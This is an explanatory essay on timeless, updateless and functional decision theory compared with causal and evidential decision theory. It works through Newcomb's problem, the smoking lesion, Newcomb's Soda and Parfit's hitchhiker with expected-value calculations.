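# Timeless and updateless decision theories: what they aim at, where they are said to win, and where other rules beat them

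## The aim: doing well when others respond to what you would do

A decision theory, as the term is used here, is a rule that takes a described situation and returns the option to choose. Philosophers have two standard ones, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). They have argued over them since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which somebody has forecast your choice before you make it. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) came out of that argument forty years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed TDT, and Wei Dai, a regular on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed UDT. Both wanted a rule that does well when other agents respond to what the chooser would do.

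The main argument for these rules is that people who followed them would end up with more money. The strength of this argument depends heavily on which problems are fair tests, because for any rule, even a silly one, someone can invent a situation that rewards people for following it.

### Expected value, and two ways to compute it

Every rule discussed here ranks options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives the example of a choice among four lottery tickets: a 50% chance of $1,000, a 90% chance of $10,000, a 10% chance of $10 and an 8% chance of $100. Their expected values are $500, $9,000, $1 and $8, so the second ticket is the best.

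Nobody quarrels with that sum. The quarrel is over which probabilities go into it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an act *a* as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and the hooked arrow stands for "if I did *a*, *o* would come about". Decision theorists disagree about how to read the arrow.

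An EDT agent reads it as evidence. She picks the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen, which means that she maximises

E[V | act = a, obs = x]

the expected value V given that she does *a* and has observed *x*. A CDT agent reads the arrow as physical effect. She picks the act whose physical effects have the highest expected value:

E[V | do(act = a), obs = x]

The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act directly, recomputes whatever the act physically causes, and leaves everything else unchanged.

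The two readings give different answers even in trivial cases. Suppose a sensible woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, you should suspect that she had a reason; perhaps a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if you could switch her choice from the $100 to the $1, she would be $99 poorer.

Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case turns this difference into an objection to EDT. A gene, CGTA, makes people fond of gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses, while gum itself gives some protection. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die against 99% of abstainers; among everyone else, 8% against 11%. Chewing helps whichever group you are in, so a CDT agent chews. An EDT agent notices that choosing gum would be bad news about her genes, and abstains, to her cost. (Some defenders of EDT deny this. They argue that she can already feel her craving, so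 the choice itself tells her nothing new. Yudkowsky remarks that the same defence is believed to commit them to CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem.)

### Why others treat us by what we would do

CDT seems sensible in the gum case. Its problems begin when there is a predictor, an agent who forecasts a choice and acts on the forecast.

Yudkowsky takes his everyday example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you stranded in the desert. Taking you home will cost him $20 in food and petrol, and he will do it only if he expects you to pay him $100 afterwards. He cares only about the money. He isn't rewarding virtue, and he has no views on decision theory. So whether you would pay him once you were home determines whether he takes you there.

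A defender of CDT can answer that reputation solves this problem. If drivers look up your record, then paying today causes rides tomorrow, and a CDT agent pays. Yudkowsky accepts that much. But reputation works only where other people judge you only by your past acts, and a driver may also notice a blush or a stutter. Reputation can also fail when everyone knows which encounter is the last. If it is the fifth, a CDT agent will cheat on the fifth. A competent predictor foresees that, so the agent has no reason to behave on the fourth, and so on back to the first.

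Yudkowsky goes further and claims that CDT gives the wrong expected values if others' treatment of us depends even to a degree of 0.0001 on what we are disposed to do. He is right about the calculation, but such a slight dependence will seldom change a choice. A shift of 0.0001 in the chance of a $1,000,000 prize is worth $100, so nobody should give up $1,000 to get it. Yudkowsky allows for this, and at that level he expects differences only in finely graded choices, such as how much money to put into each of several strategies. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how well people can tell what others are disposed to do.

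TDT and UDT agents both take into account how others respond to what they would do. A TDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the computation she runs, everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. A UDT agent follows the policy (a plan with a response for each possible observation) that looked best before she observed anything.

### Three kinds of problem

An agent who ends up richer than another has not always made better decisions. Gum-chewers in the example die more often than abstainers, even though chewing was the right choice for all of them. Yudkowsky therefore sorts problems by which facts about an agent determine her payoff.

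In an *action-determined* problem, the payoff depends on the agent only through acts she has already performed. Suppose Randy, a CDT agent, must press either a brown button that delivers $1,000 or an orange one that delivers $10,000. He presses orange, and no agent with any other rule could do better. CDT is the right rule for every problem of this kind, provided the agent considers all the effects of her act. Suppose the orange button also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due on Wednesday, and Randy knows this but ignores it. He still presses orange and gets $10,000, when brown would have brought him $1,001,000.

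A *decision-determined* problem is one where the payoff depends on the agent only through what she does or would do in the choices she faces. Newcomb's problem is the standard case. You may take an opaque box alone, or that box together with a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she forecast that you would leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. The predictor would fill the box the same way whether you reached your choice by calculation or by reciting the alphabet. Yudkowsky thinks a CDT agent here resembles Randy with his deposit, because she knows that the kind of choice she makes bears on the contents of the box but ignores this when choosing.

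Yudkowsky has no single name for the remaining problems, in which the payoff also depends on how or why the agent decides. These can be called *rule-dependent*. His example is the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence shows a mother box A, with $1,000, and box B, with $2,000, and will kill her daughter unless she picks A because it comes first in the alphabet. Picking A because she has worked out that it would save her daughter will not help, since the superintelligence reads her thoughts and does not accept that reason. If she could rewrite her own mind, she would do well to make herself choose alphabetically on that one occasion. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd to conclude that choosing alphabetically is the rational way to choose, and it is hard to disagree.

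These kinds of problem are harder to tell apart than the examples suggest. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since what you did is one case of what you do or would do, but not every decision-determined problem is action-determined. Nozick's own version of Newcomb's problem is rule-dependent, because in a footnote he has the predictor leave the box empty for anyone she expects to decide by tossing a coin. A record of payoffs isn't enough to classify a problem; one also has to look at how the payoffs come about. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month, so the choice seems to fix the result. But the result also depends on genes, since B causes only one day of illness in people with a certain gene, none of whom happens to have taken it.

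Yudkowsky and Soares drew roughly the same line in 2017. They call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. This excludes problems in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to followers of EDT, or pays people for what they *would* do in some other problem that they never face.

### Reflective consistency and Gloria

Yudkowsky tests a decision rule for reflective consistency, which means that an agent who uses the rule should not wish, by her own standards, that she had a different one. His character Abby fails this test because she has a quirk that makes her take the alphabetically first option whenever there are exactly four. With the lottery tickets above, she picks "Eight percent chance of winning $100" and gives up about $9,000 on average. The choice feels sensible to her when she makes it, but when she compares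 what happens to people with and without the quirk, she can see that she would do better without it.

A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem next week is in a similar position. If she can change her rule to one-boxing before the predictor makes the forecast, the change will cause the box to be full, so she should make it by CDT's own standard.

The test is too crude on its own. The Alphabetical Box would make any sane maximiser wish for another rule, so failing the test does not prove irrationality. An irrational agent can also pass. Someone who values his way of thinking above every possible prize will never want to change it. Neither will a strict alphabetiser, as Yudkowsky jokes in a footnote, since no decision theory comes before "alphabetical". He therefore applies the test only to decision-determined problems, for which he imagines an agent named Gloria.

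Gloria lists the ways an agent could decide in the problem, works out the expected payoff for agents who decide each way, and chooses the way with the highest. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, agents who take both boxes get $1,000 nine times in ten and $1,001,000 once in ten, an average of $101,000. Agents who take only the opaque box get $1,000,000 nine times in ten and nothing once in ten, an average of $900,000, so Gloria takes only the opaque box.

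No agent can beat Gloria on decision-determined problems. Let f(d) be the expected payoff of agents who decide in way d. In these problems f is the same function for everyone, and Gloria, who knows f, decides in the way that maximizes it. Any other agent gets f(d) for some d, which cannot exceed that maximum.

A CDT agent can do as well as Gloria by precommitting, that is, by binding herself in advance to a later choice. Unlike Gloria, though, she needs advance warning. If she knows only that *some* problem of this kind may come up, her best resolution is "I will do whatever Gloria would do", which amounts to adopting Gloria's decision theory.

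The result is true by construction, but it assumes that Gloria knows f completely. It therefore gives no guidance in realistic versions of Parfit's desert road, where some people blush more easily than others and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then do not. The result also assumes that f stays fixed while Gloria consults it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a game in which someone keeps a copy of an agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy acts. Everyone else can win by acting differently, but the original loses whatever she picks. If Gloria were the original, she would have no fixed f to consult, because the best option would always be one she does not take. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the game as unfair to the copied agent, and they concede that they have no principled way to convert it into an equivalent test for a different rule.

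Yudkowsky claims only that a CDT agent facing a decision-determined problem will wish she were Gloria. The construction does not show that Gloria is rational, and he does not claim that it does. One can accept his claim and still take both boxes. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, has a character named Rachel who takes both and admits that she would be richer if she were the type to refuse the $1,000. She envies that type their options but still thinks that one should take the $1,000 whichever type one is. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) gives the same verdict on a version where both boxes are transparent, saying that people who rationally take both mostly leave with $1,000, while almost all who irrationally take one leave with a million.

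The two camps are partly answering different questions. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, quotes a reader who changed sides on Newcomb's problem when he stopped asking which decision pays best at the time and began asking which decision theory pays best. Gloria is the right answer to the second question. Rachel would say that the second question was never the relevant one, and nothing in the way Gloria is constructed requires Rachel to accept it.

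### Two questions that separate the theories

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents a decision problem as a causal graph and gives every variable a second node for the mechanism behind it. The mechanism behind the agent's decision is her decision rule. In this graph, a predictor's forecast depends on the rule rather than on the decision. One can then compare the theories compactly by asking which of the two nodes an agent manipulates, and how.

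Decision theories differ in what an agent supposes when she weighs an option. An EDT agent supposes that she has learned of the act, and a CDT agent supposes a physical change. TDT, UDT and functional decision theory (FDT), the 2017 restatement by Yudkowsky and Soares of the ideas behind the other two, have the agent suppose that a computation gives a certain output. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) explains this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you hear that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the other shows, although no signal has passed between them. Someone who imagines the product coming out differently should imagine both displays changing. Likewise, an agent who imagines her own reasoning ending differently should imagine a different forecast from anyone who has reproduced that reasoning.

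Decision rules also differ in whether an agent ranks her options again after she observes something. Under most rules, she discards the possibilities that the observation excludes and ranks her options using those that remain. An updateless agent keeps to the policy that ranked highest on her prior, the probabilities she gave to possible worlds before observing anything. That policy can still respond to evidence. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai 2009), an agent states the probability of red before each draw from an urn with five red and five white balls, and is scored for accuracy. The best policy, judged before any draw, is to state the share of red balls still in the urn, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent with that policy responds to each ball as an ordinary updater would. The two act differently only when what the agent would do in one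 situation affects how she fares in another that she has since ruled out.

| | Supposes evidence from the act | Supposes physical effects of the act | Supposes an output of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Re-ranks after observing** | EDT | CDT | TDT |
| **Keeps the earlier ranking** | updateless EDT | updateless CDT | UDT, FDT |

The two questions are independent. An updateless CDT agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, but she still defects against an exact twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because her policy does not physically cause her twin's. An FDT agent cooperates with her twin. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an FDT agent maximises E[V | do(policy)], where she does not condition on any observation and the *do* intervenes on every instance of the computation.

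The placements in the right-hand column are tentative. MacDermott and colleagues do not place TDT at all, and they believed that nobody had yet published a rule for the cell it occupies here. TDT is in that cell because its user sets the output of a computation while taking what she has seen as given, but the fit is loose. A rule that strictly fit the cell would take both boxes when both are transparent, whereas Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that any reflectively consistent theory would pass up the extra thousand. MacDermott and colleagues note that Wei Dai intended an evidential reading of UDT, but they prefer to group it with FDT because the two theories appear to involve the same kind of dependence. That comparison is hard to make while neither theory has a formal definition.

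That missing definition is a weakness. In principle, one can learn the probabilities CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to people like oneself, in a way no predictor could foresee, and recording the results. But nobody knows what experiment would show how the world would differ if a computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and in their worked examples they give the agent the answer.

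### Where the theories came from

The idea that one should choose by disposition or plan, rather than act by act, predates these theories. As McClennen summarises it in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (online 2009), David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* concluded that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even where another act would maximise one's own utility. MacDermott and colleagues list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) among the proposals to select the best policy instead of the best action. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* appeared in May 2006, with the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

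Most of the rest happened on LessWrong within a year or so; Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* gives the dates. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks you to pay for a coin toss you have already lost. On 13 August Wei Dai published the post with the urn, remarking that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon. Yudkowsky's summary of TDT followed six days later. In the comments Wei Dai described a game where a player earns more by entering a CDT program than a TDT one. Yudkowsky replied that one could call the game out of bounds, since he had designed TDT for cases where the other side responds directly to your behaviour and not to how your decision depends on theirs.

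In February 2010 Wei Dai fixed a flaw in his first version of updateless decision theory by having the agent choose among whole policies. As McAllister (2011) describes it in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before receiving any input, chooses the best mapping, and then uses it to look up its output. Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT also came out in 2010. In the October 2017 paper on FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares reported that they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem on which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

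## Newcomb's problem: a prediction made before the choice

The physicist William Newcomb devised this puzzle, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box that holds $1,000. Before you choose, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicts that you will take it alone, leaves it empty otherwise, and goes away. To your knowledge, she has never been wrong about your choices, and she has often been right about other people's.

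| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, and two-boxers rely on it. One-boxers point out that nearly all previous players who took only the closed box got $1 million, while nearly all who took both got $1,000.

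According to the encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem*, Nozick found that almost everybody thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey that the article cites, where 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* adds the rule that the predictor never plays with the same person twice, so nobody can gain from building a reputation for leaving the $1,000 behind.

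### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever option you take. People who take one box then average

1,000,000p

and people who take both average

1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

With p at 90%, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, the figures Gloria used. With p at 99%, the accuracy Yudkowsky and Soares assume, the averages are $990,000 and $11,000. They are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005, so one-boxers do better on average against any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold is so low because the possible prize is a thousand times the sure one. If the open box held $500,000, the threshold would be 75%.

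The predictor's overall record can mislead. If she is right about one-boxers with probability a and about two-boxers with probability b, one-boxers do better on average only if a + b is more than 1.001. A predictor who fills every box would have a perfect record if all her past players had taken one box. But she is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so a + b is exactly 1, and everybody should take both boxes. To avoid this problem, Yudkowsky stipulates that the predictor has shown she can tell the two kinds of player apart.

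These figures are all averages over groups of players. To use them when choosing, an agent must assume that the contents of the closed box vary with the option she is considering. An EDT agent assumes this because her choice is evidence about the prediction. A TDT agent assumes it for a different reason.

### The TDT calculation

Yudkowsky illustrates the prediction with Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At seven in the morning, the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings. She plays the copy a recording that says the closed box is already full or already empty and asks for a choice. She then fills the real box or leaves it empty, depending on what the copy chooses. At eight, the real Andy hears the same recording and makes his choice.

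An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from Andy's state at seven to the copy's choice, and another from that state to Andy's own choice an hour later. This graph leaves something out. It implies that once you know everything about the common cause, its separate effects should be independent. But imagine that two calculators like those on Mars and Venus, now in Mongolia and on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both. You haven't done the sum, but somebody reliable has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a 50% chance. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance of the first number in Mongolia and the second on Neptune, and a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25. In fact the ticket is worth less than ten cents, because the calculators will almost certainly show the same number.

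Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. The node represents the chooser's uncertainty about a calculation she has not finished. She remains uncertain after examining all the machinery. He does not claim that the result physically acts on the machinery.

Andy's problem has the same form, and a TDT agent in his place would reason as follows.

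1. Draw the ordinary causes: Andy's earlier state, the forecast, the contents of the closed box, Andy's act and the money he receives.
2. Add a node for the output of the calculation by which Andy decides.
3. Draw arrows from this node to both the forecast and the act, which gives two routes to the money:
   - output → act → money
   - output → forecast → contents of the closed box → money
4. Set the node to "closed box only" and follow both routes. With an exact copy, the box is full and Andy gets $1,000,000. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, he averages $900,000.
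5. Set the node to "both boxes" and do the same. With an exact copy, the box is empty and he gets $1,000. With the 90% predictor, he averages $101,000.
6. Return the output with the higher value, which is "closed box only".

A predictor can forecast a person's choice well without copying that person, just as the young Gauss knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one at a time. For example, it might simulate many simplified versions of Andy, the person choosing, in rooms with differently coloured walls. If 999 in 1,000 take one box, it might forecast with 99.9% confidence that the real Andy will too.

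Yudkowsky's treatment of imperfect predictors is less secure than his treatment of exact copies. A rough forecast is a different calculation from Andy's, so it is not obvious that one node should determine both. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's calculation to the forecast and attaches a probability to it. He chooses this direction because changing how Andy decides would change the forecast, but changing the forecast would not change Andy. He calls the reasoning somewhat ad hoc, since causal graphs were not designed for uncertainty about mathematics. The calculations for the 90% predictor depend on this step.

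### Why a CDT agent takes both

A CDT agent sets only the act and cuts every arrow leading into it, so supposing a different act doesn't change how likely she thinks each prediction is. If q is her probability that the closed box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000q to her, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of q. Giving her the graph with the extra node would not change this, because she would still set only the act.

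Yudkowsky objects that a CDT agent makes an exception of itself. He imagines Bob, a CDT agent who has watched a thousand games in which the predictor was always right. When Bob sees the next player reach for only the closed box, he expects it to hold a million dollars. But on his own turn, he expects the closed box to be empty even if he takes only that box.

Bob cannot assume that his choice is independent of the forecast, because the predictor studied him to make it. He could answer that choosing an act cuts it off from its usual causes, as when an experimenter sets a variable by hand. But people's decisions have causes too. Medical researchers toss coins to assign patients to treatments because their own choices might depend on things that also affect the result.

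Bob also needs to be careful about q. Suppose 63 of the last 100 boxes were full, and he takes 63% as the chance that his is. He is then offered a third option, which is to take both boxes and bet $100 that the closed one is full. The bet returns $500 if it is, so at 63% he expects to gain $215. He accepts, but the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left the closed one empty, so he loses his $100. A CDT agent can avoid this loss if she knows her own habits and uses the percentage of full boxes among two-boxers, but then she has to predict her choice before she makes it.

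In a variant of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Yudkowsky describes, the predictor decides whether to fill the closed box either before you choose or after seeing your choice. A second predictor, who is never wrong, announces that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor will act afterwards, or you will take one box and the first predictor has already acted. If a CDT agent expects to take both boxes, she should take one, because her choice will cause the closed box to be full or empty. If she expects to take one, she should take both, because the first predictor has already acted. An EDT agent takes only the closed box and gets the million.

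Part of the dispute is over what "if" means. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, stated CDT in terms of what would happen if one acted a certain way. Suppose a woman is in fact going to take both boxes and says, "If I took only the closed box, the predictor would have forecast it." On their reading her sentence is false, even if the predictor never errs. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that ordinary English works like this. If a man insists on eight hours' sleep and got up at eight today, he might well be right to say, "If I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten." But the same paper allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate what their conditional means, so English usage cannot refute them. They still need to show that an agent should choose by that conditional.

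A TDT agent has her own difficulty here, because she must imagine her calculation giving outputs that it does not actually give. This becomes harder when two programs can read each other.

### Chewing gum and the smoking lesion

Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain how his problem differed from cases where nearly everyone thinks dominance is right. One of these is the chewing-gum case, for which Yudkowsky gives the death rates in the table below.

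| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| **Gene present** | 89% | 99% |
| **Gene absent** | 8% | 11% |

(In his story an earlier study had found that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers died. Those figures can't come from this table, in which chewers never do worse than 89% or abstainers better than 11%.)

An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about her genes. Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene. She then estimates her risk of death at 80.9% if she chews gum and 19.8% if she doesn't, so she chooses not to chew.

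The TDT calculation has the same steps as before. The ordinary causes are the gene, the chewing and the abscess. The agent adds a node for the output of her calculation and draws an arrow from it to the chewing. She draws none to the gene, because nothing about her genes depends on how her calculation comes out. If g is her probability of having the gene, her risk of death is

0.89g + 0.08(1 − g) if she chews, and

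0.99g + 0.11(1 − g) if she does not.

Chewing is safer by between 3 and 10 percentage points, whatever g is. At g = 50%, the risk is 48.5% with chewing and 55% without. So a TDT agent chews, as a CDT agent does.

The gene has to influence people's choices even when they think about them. In a population of CDT agents, everyone who had read the research would chew, and chewing would no longer indicate the gene. Yudkowsky therefore supposes that people without the gene reason as EDT agents and that carriers reason in some other way. The gene determines which calculation a person runs, but it doesn't alter what either calculation returns. If a carrier imagines her own calculation returning "don't chew", she has to imagine every other carrier abstaining too. Abstaining would then no longer indicate good genes, and more carriers would die.

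The defence of EDT that appeals to the agent's craving is incomplete if she can't feel the craving. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that she can still make a tentative decision, treat it as evidence about herself, and decide again, repeating this until her answer settles. It may never settle. If it does, according to Eells, she chews, but she also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with a version of the smoking lesion problem that has the same stakes. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. Someone who faced both problems repeatedly would do best by taking one box and smoking. A CDT agent smokes but takes both boxes, and an EDT agent takes one box but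 refuses to smoke. Gibbard and Harper thought that the two problems had the same structure and that nobody could therefore consistently take one box and smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer by imagining two offers to a CDT agent. Before the predictor makes the forecast, she can bind herself to take one box, and before the cancer spreads, she can bind herself not to smoke. She would readily accept the first offer, because it would cause the box to be full, and decline the second. So the problems differ by her own standards. But she can grant this and still take both boxes, because the offers show only that the problems differ when she can commit in advance. By the time she chooses, she cannot physically influence the forecast, just as she cannot influence the lesion.

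Yudkowsky's case of the two sodas shows the difference more clearly. Researchers give you one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later gets $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla, and its drinkers get no such payment. You then choose an ice cream, and you get $1,000 if you choose vanilla. Of past subjects who ate chocolate, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. Chocolate-eaters therefore average $900,000 and vanilla-eaters $101,000, the same averages as one-boxers and two-boxers. Yet a TDT agent eats vanilla, because the researchers assigned the sodas without regard to how anyone would reason.

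An EDT agent eats chocolate. If asked to commit before drinking the soda, she would have chosen vanilla, because her choice would then have given her no evidence about which soda she would get. When Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends, three took one box and all four ended up choosing vanilla. This is a small sample, but it shows that someone can take one box without being an EDT agent.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

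One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational, but ending up poorer doesn't by itself show that a choice was irrational. People who choose vanilla ice cream in Newcomb's Soda can also expect to be poorer, and a TDT agent still thinks they chose correctly. One-boxers must also show that the money depended on the choice in a way that matters.

Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor rewards people whom she expects to be irrational, irrational people will be rich. David Lewis likewise argues in *Why Aincha Rich* that no millions were available to the two-boxers when they chose. He suggests saying that the predictor "pre-rewarded" irrationality, so that nobody thinks the irrational choice caused the reward.

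Joyce has Rachel, who took the $1,000, defend her choice to Irene, who refused it and is rich. Rachel argues that she knew what type of person she was, and so did the psychologist who made the forecast, so it was reasonable for her to think that her account held no million and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene takes Rachel's envy as an admission that Rachel chose badly, but Rachel denies this.

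Yudkowsky answers that Newcomb's predictor ignores people's reasons and fills the box for anyone she expects to take it alone. He contrasts her with a predictor who hates the followers of some theory Q and leaves the box empty for all of them, whatever they do. Those followers have a real grievance, but they have no reason to leave the $1,000 and, like everyone else, should take both boxes. Rachel faces Newcomb's predictor, so she only has to wish that she were someone who takes one box, not that she had other genes or a worse education.

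Yudkowsky and Soares add that Gibbard and Harper assume what they need to prove when they reply that the problem rewards irrationality. That reply may explain why a rule we already know to be bad, such as choosing alphabetically, succeeds, but it is no argument against a new rule when the dispute is over whether taking one box is irrational.

I think this answers the charge that the predictor is biased against rational people, but not Rachel's objection, which was never about bias. She can agree that the predictor looks only at choices and still insist that, when she chose, nothing she could do would have put money in the account. A TDT agent thinks she is leaving something out, because the psychologist had predicted the very calculation she was running.

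Nozick's original predictor did consider how you decide, since she penalized people who tossed a coin. Her rule closes a loophole. Suppose you use a coin that comes up "one box" 51% of the time, and the predictor can only guess the likelier result. Without the rule, she fills the box and you average $1,000,490, which is more than you would get by always taking one box. Yudkowsky instead assumes either that you have no coin or that the predictor can foresee how it lands. If she can foresee it, tossing the coin averages only $510,490. Under either assumption, the predictor doesn't need to consider how you decide.

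### What a CDT agent would turn herself into

A CDT agent who sees Newcomb's problem coming will want to change her rule, as the test of reflective consistency showed. Suppose she can change it on Sunday, and a predictor who never errs will examine her on Monday. If she adds the exception "in Newcomb's problem, take only the closed box", she causes the predictor to fill that box on Monday and gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

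Yudkowsky's conclusion that such an agent would turn herself wholly into Gloria goes too far. Suppose another equally good predictor examined her on Friday, foresaw everything she would do from Sunday on, and has already filled a box or left it empty. When she chooses her new rule on Sunday, according to CDT, no rule she adopts can affect what is in that box, and a rule that takes only that box would forfeit $1,000. She therefore writes a rule that takes one box when the predictor examined her after the change and both boxes when it examined her before. The Friday predictor foresaw this and so left the box empty.

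Suppose she will play ten games based on Friday's examination and ten based on Monday's. If she never changed her rule, she would collect $20,000. With the new rule, she collects $10,000 from the first ten and $10,000,000 from the rest. Gloria, who always takes only the closed box, collects $20,000,000. If the agent changed her rule earlier, the new rule would cover more games, but she would still take both boxes whenever the forecast was made before the change.

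## Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Derek Parfit's story of a stranded motorist needs only ordinary people, unlike Newcomb's problem, where a defender of CDT may wonder why a decision rule should do well against a predictor nobody has ever met. Yudkowsky calls Parfit's story the best intuitive reason he has heard for taking dispositions into account.

A woman's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. She stops the only other driver around and promises him a large reward if he takes her home, where she keeps her money. She can't lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. She also never does what she knows will be worse for her, and once she is home, paying him will be worse for her. So she knows she would break her promise. The driver can see this, and he leaves her in the desert. She would have been better off as someone who keeps promises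 even when doing so is worse for her.

### How well the driver has to read people

In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and the promised reward is $100. If he thinks the hitchhiker will pay with probability p, he expects to gain 100p − 20 dollars by rescuing her. This is positive whenever p is above 20%, so he can have a selfish reason to rescue her even if he thinks she probably won't pay.

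Suppose that the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her. The driver recognises payers and refusers correctly with probability a, and he rescues only those he takes for payers. Payers then average

a(1,000,000 − 100)

and refusers, who get home only when he misreads them, average

1,000,000(1 − a).

Payers and refusers average the same amount when the driver's accuracy, a, is 1,000,000/1,999,900, or about 50.0025%. Payers do better on average with any driver more accurate than that. If he is right 99% of the time, payers average $989,901 and refusers average $10,000.

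This threshold assumes that the driver acts on his reading, which a selfish driver won't always do. Suppose half of all travellers would pay and he is right 70% of the time. A traveller he takes for a refuser still has a 30% chance of paying. That chance is worth $30 to him, more than the rescue costs him, so he rescues everyone and refusers end up $100 ahead of payers. With this mix of travellers, he should leave apparent refusers behind only if he is right more than 80% of the time. If only a fifth of travellers would pay, any accuracy above 50% is enough.

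### Why CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay

Once a CDT agent is in town, nothing she does can undo the rescue. Paying would cost her $100 and get her nothing, so she refuses.

An EDT agent also refuses to pay, although she takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, where her choice is evidence about the contents of a box she can't see into. The hitchhiker already knows that she is safe when she decides whether to pay, so paying would give her no new evidence about the rescue and would leave her $100 poorer.

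If these agents can foresee in the desert what they will do in town, neither can honestly promise to pay. Both would gladly sign a binding contract if the driver had one.

A CDT agent who cares about keeping her word may not need the contract. If breaking a promise would bother her more than losing $100, she will pay, and the driver will see that she will. The decision rules lead to different outcomes in this case only if the traveller cares about nothing except getting home and keeping her money.

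### The driver has no interest in her reasons

Yudkowsky uses the story to answer an objection to every problem that involves a predictor. According to the objection, decision-making is for choosing acts by their effects, and a predictor who responds to the decision itself adds an effect that decision-making was never meant to handle. This is much like rewarding people for believing that the sky is green.

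But Parfit's driver tries to predict what a traveller will do because he wants the money, not because he wants to reward a way of thinking. He could treat travellers as sealed boxes, some of which produce $100 when he carries them out of the desert and some of which produce nothing. He leaves the second kind behind because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "those things are heavy." Anyone who deals with other people has similar reasons to predict what they will do. The case matters so much to defenders of TDT and UDT because it gives them a predictor with an ordinary motive.

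Yudkowsky, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a reference page he last updated in 2016, makes the psychologist Paul Ekman the driver because he has spent his life studying facial expressions. But a face can also show what someone believes they will do, so even Ekman, if he judged by sincerity, would rescue people who wrongly believe that they will pay. At 99% accuracy, these self-deceivers average $990,000, which is $99 more than honest payers get.

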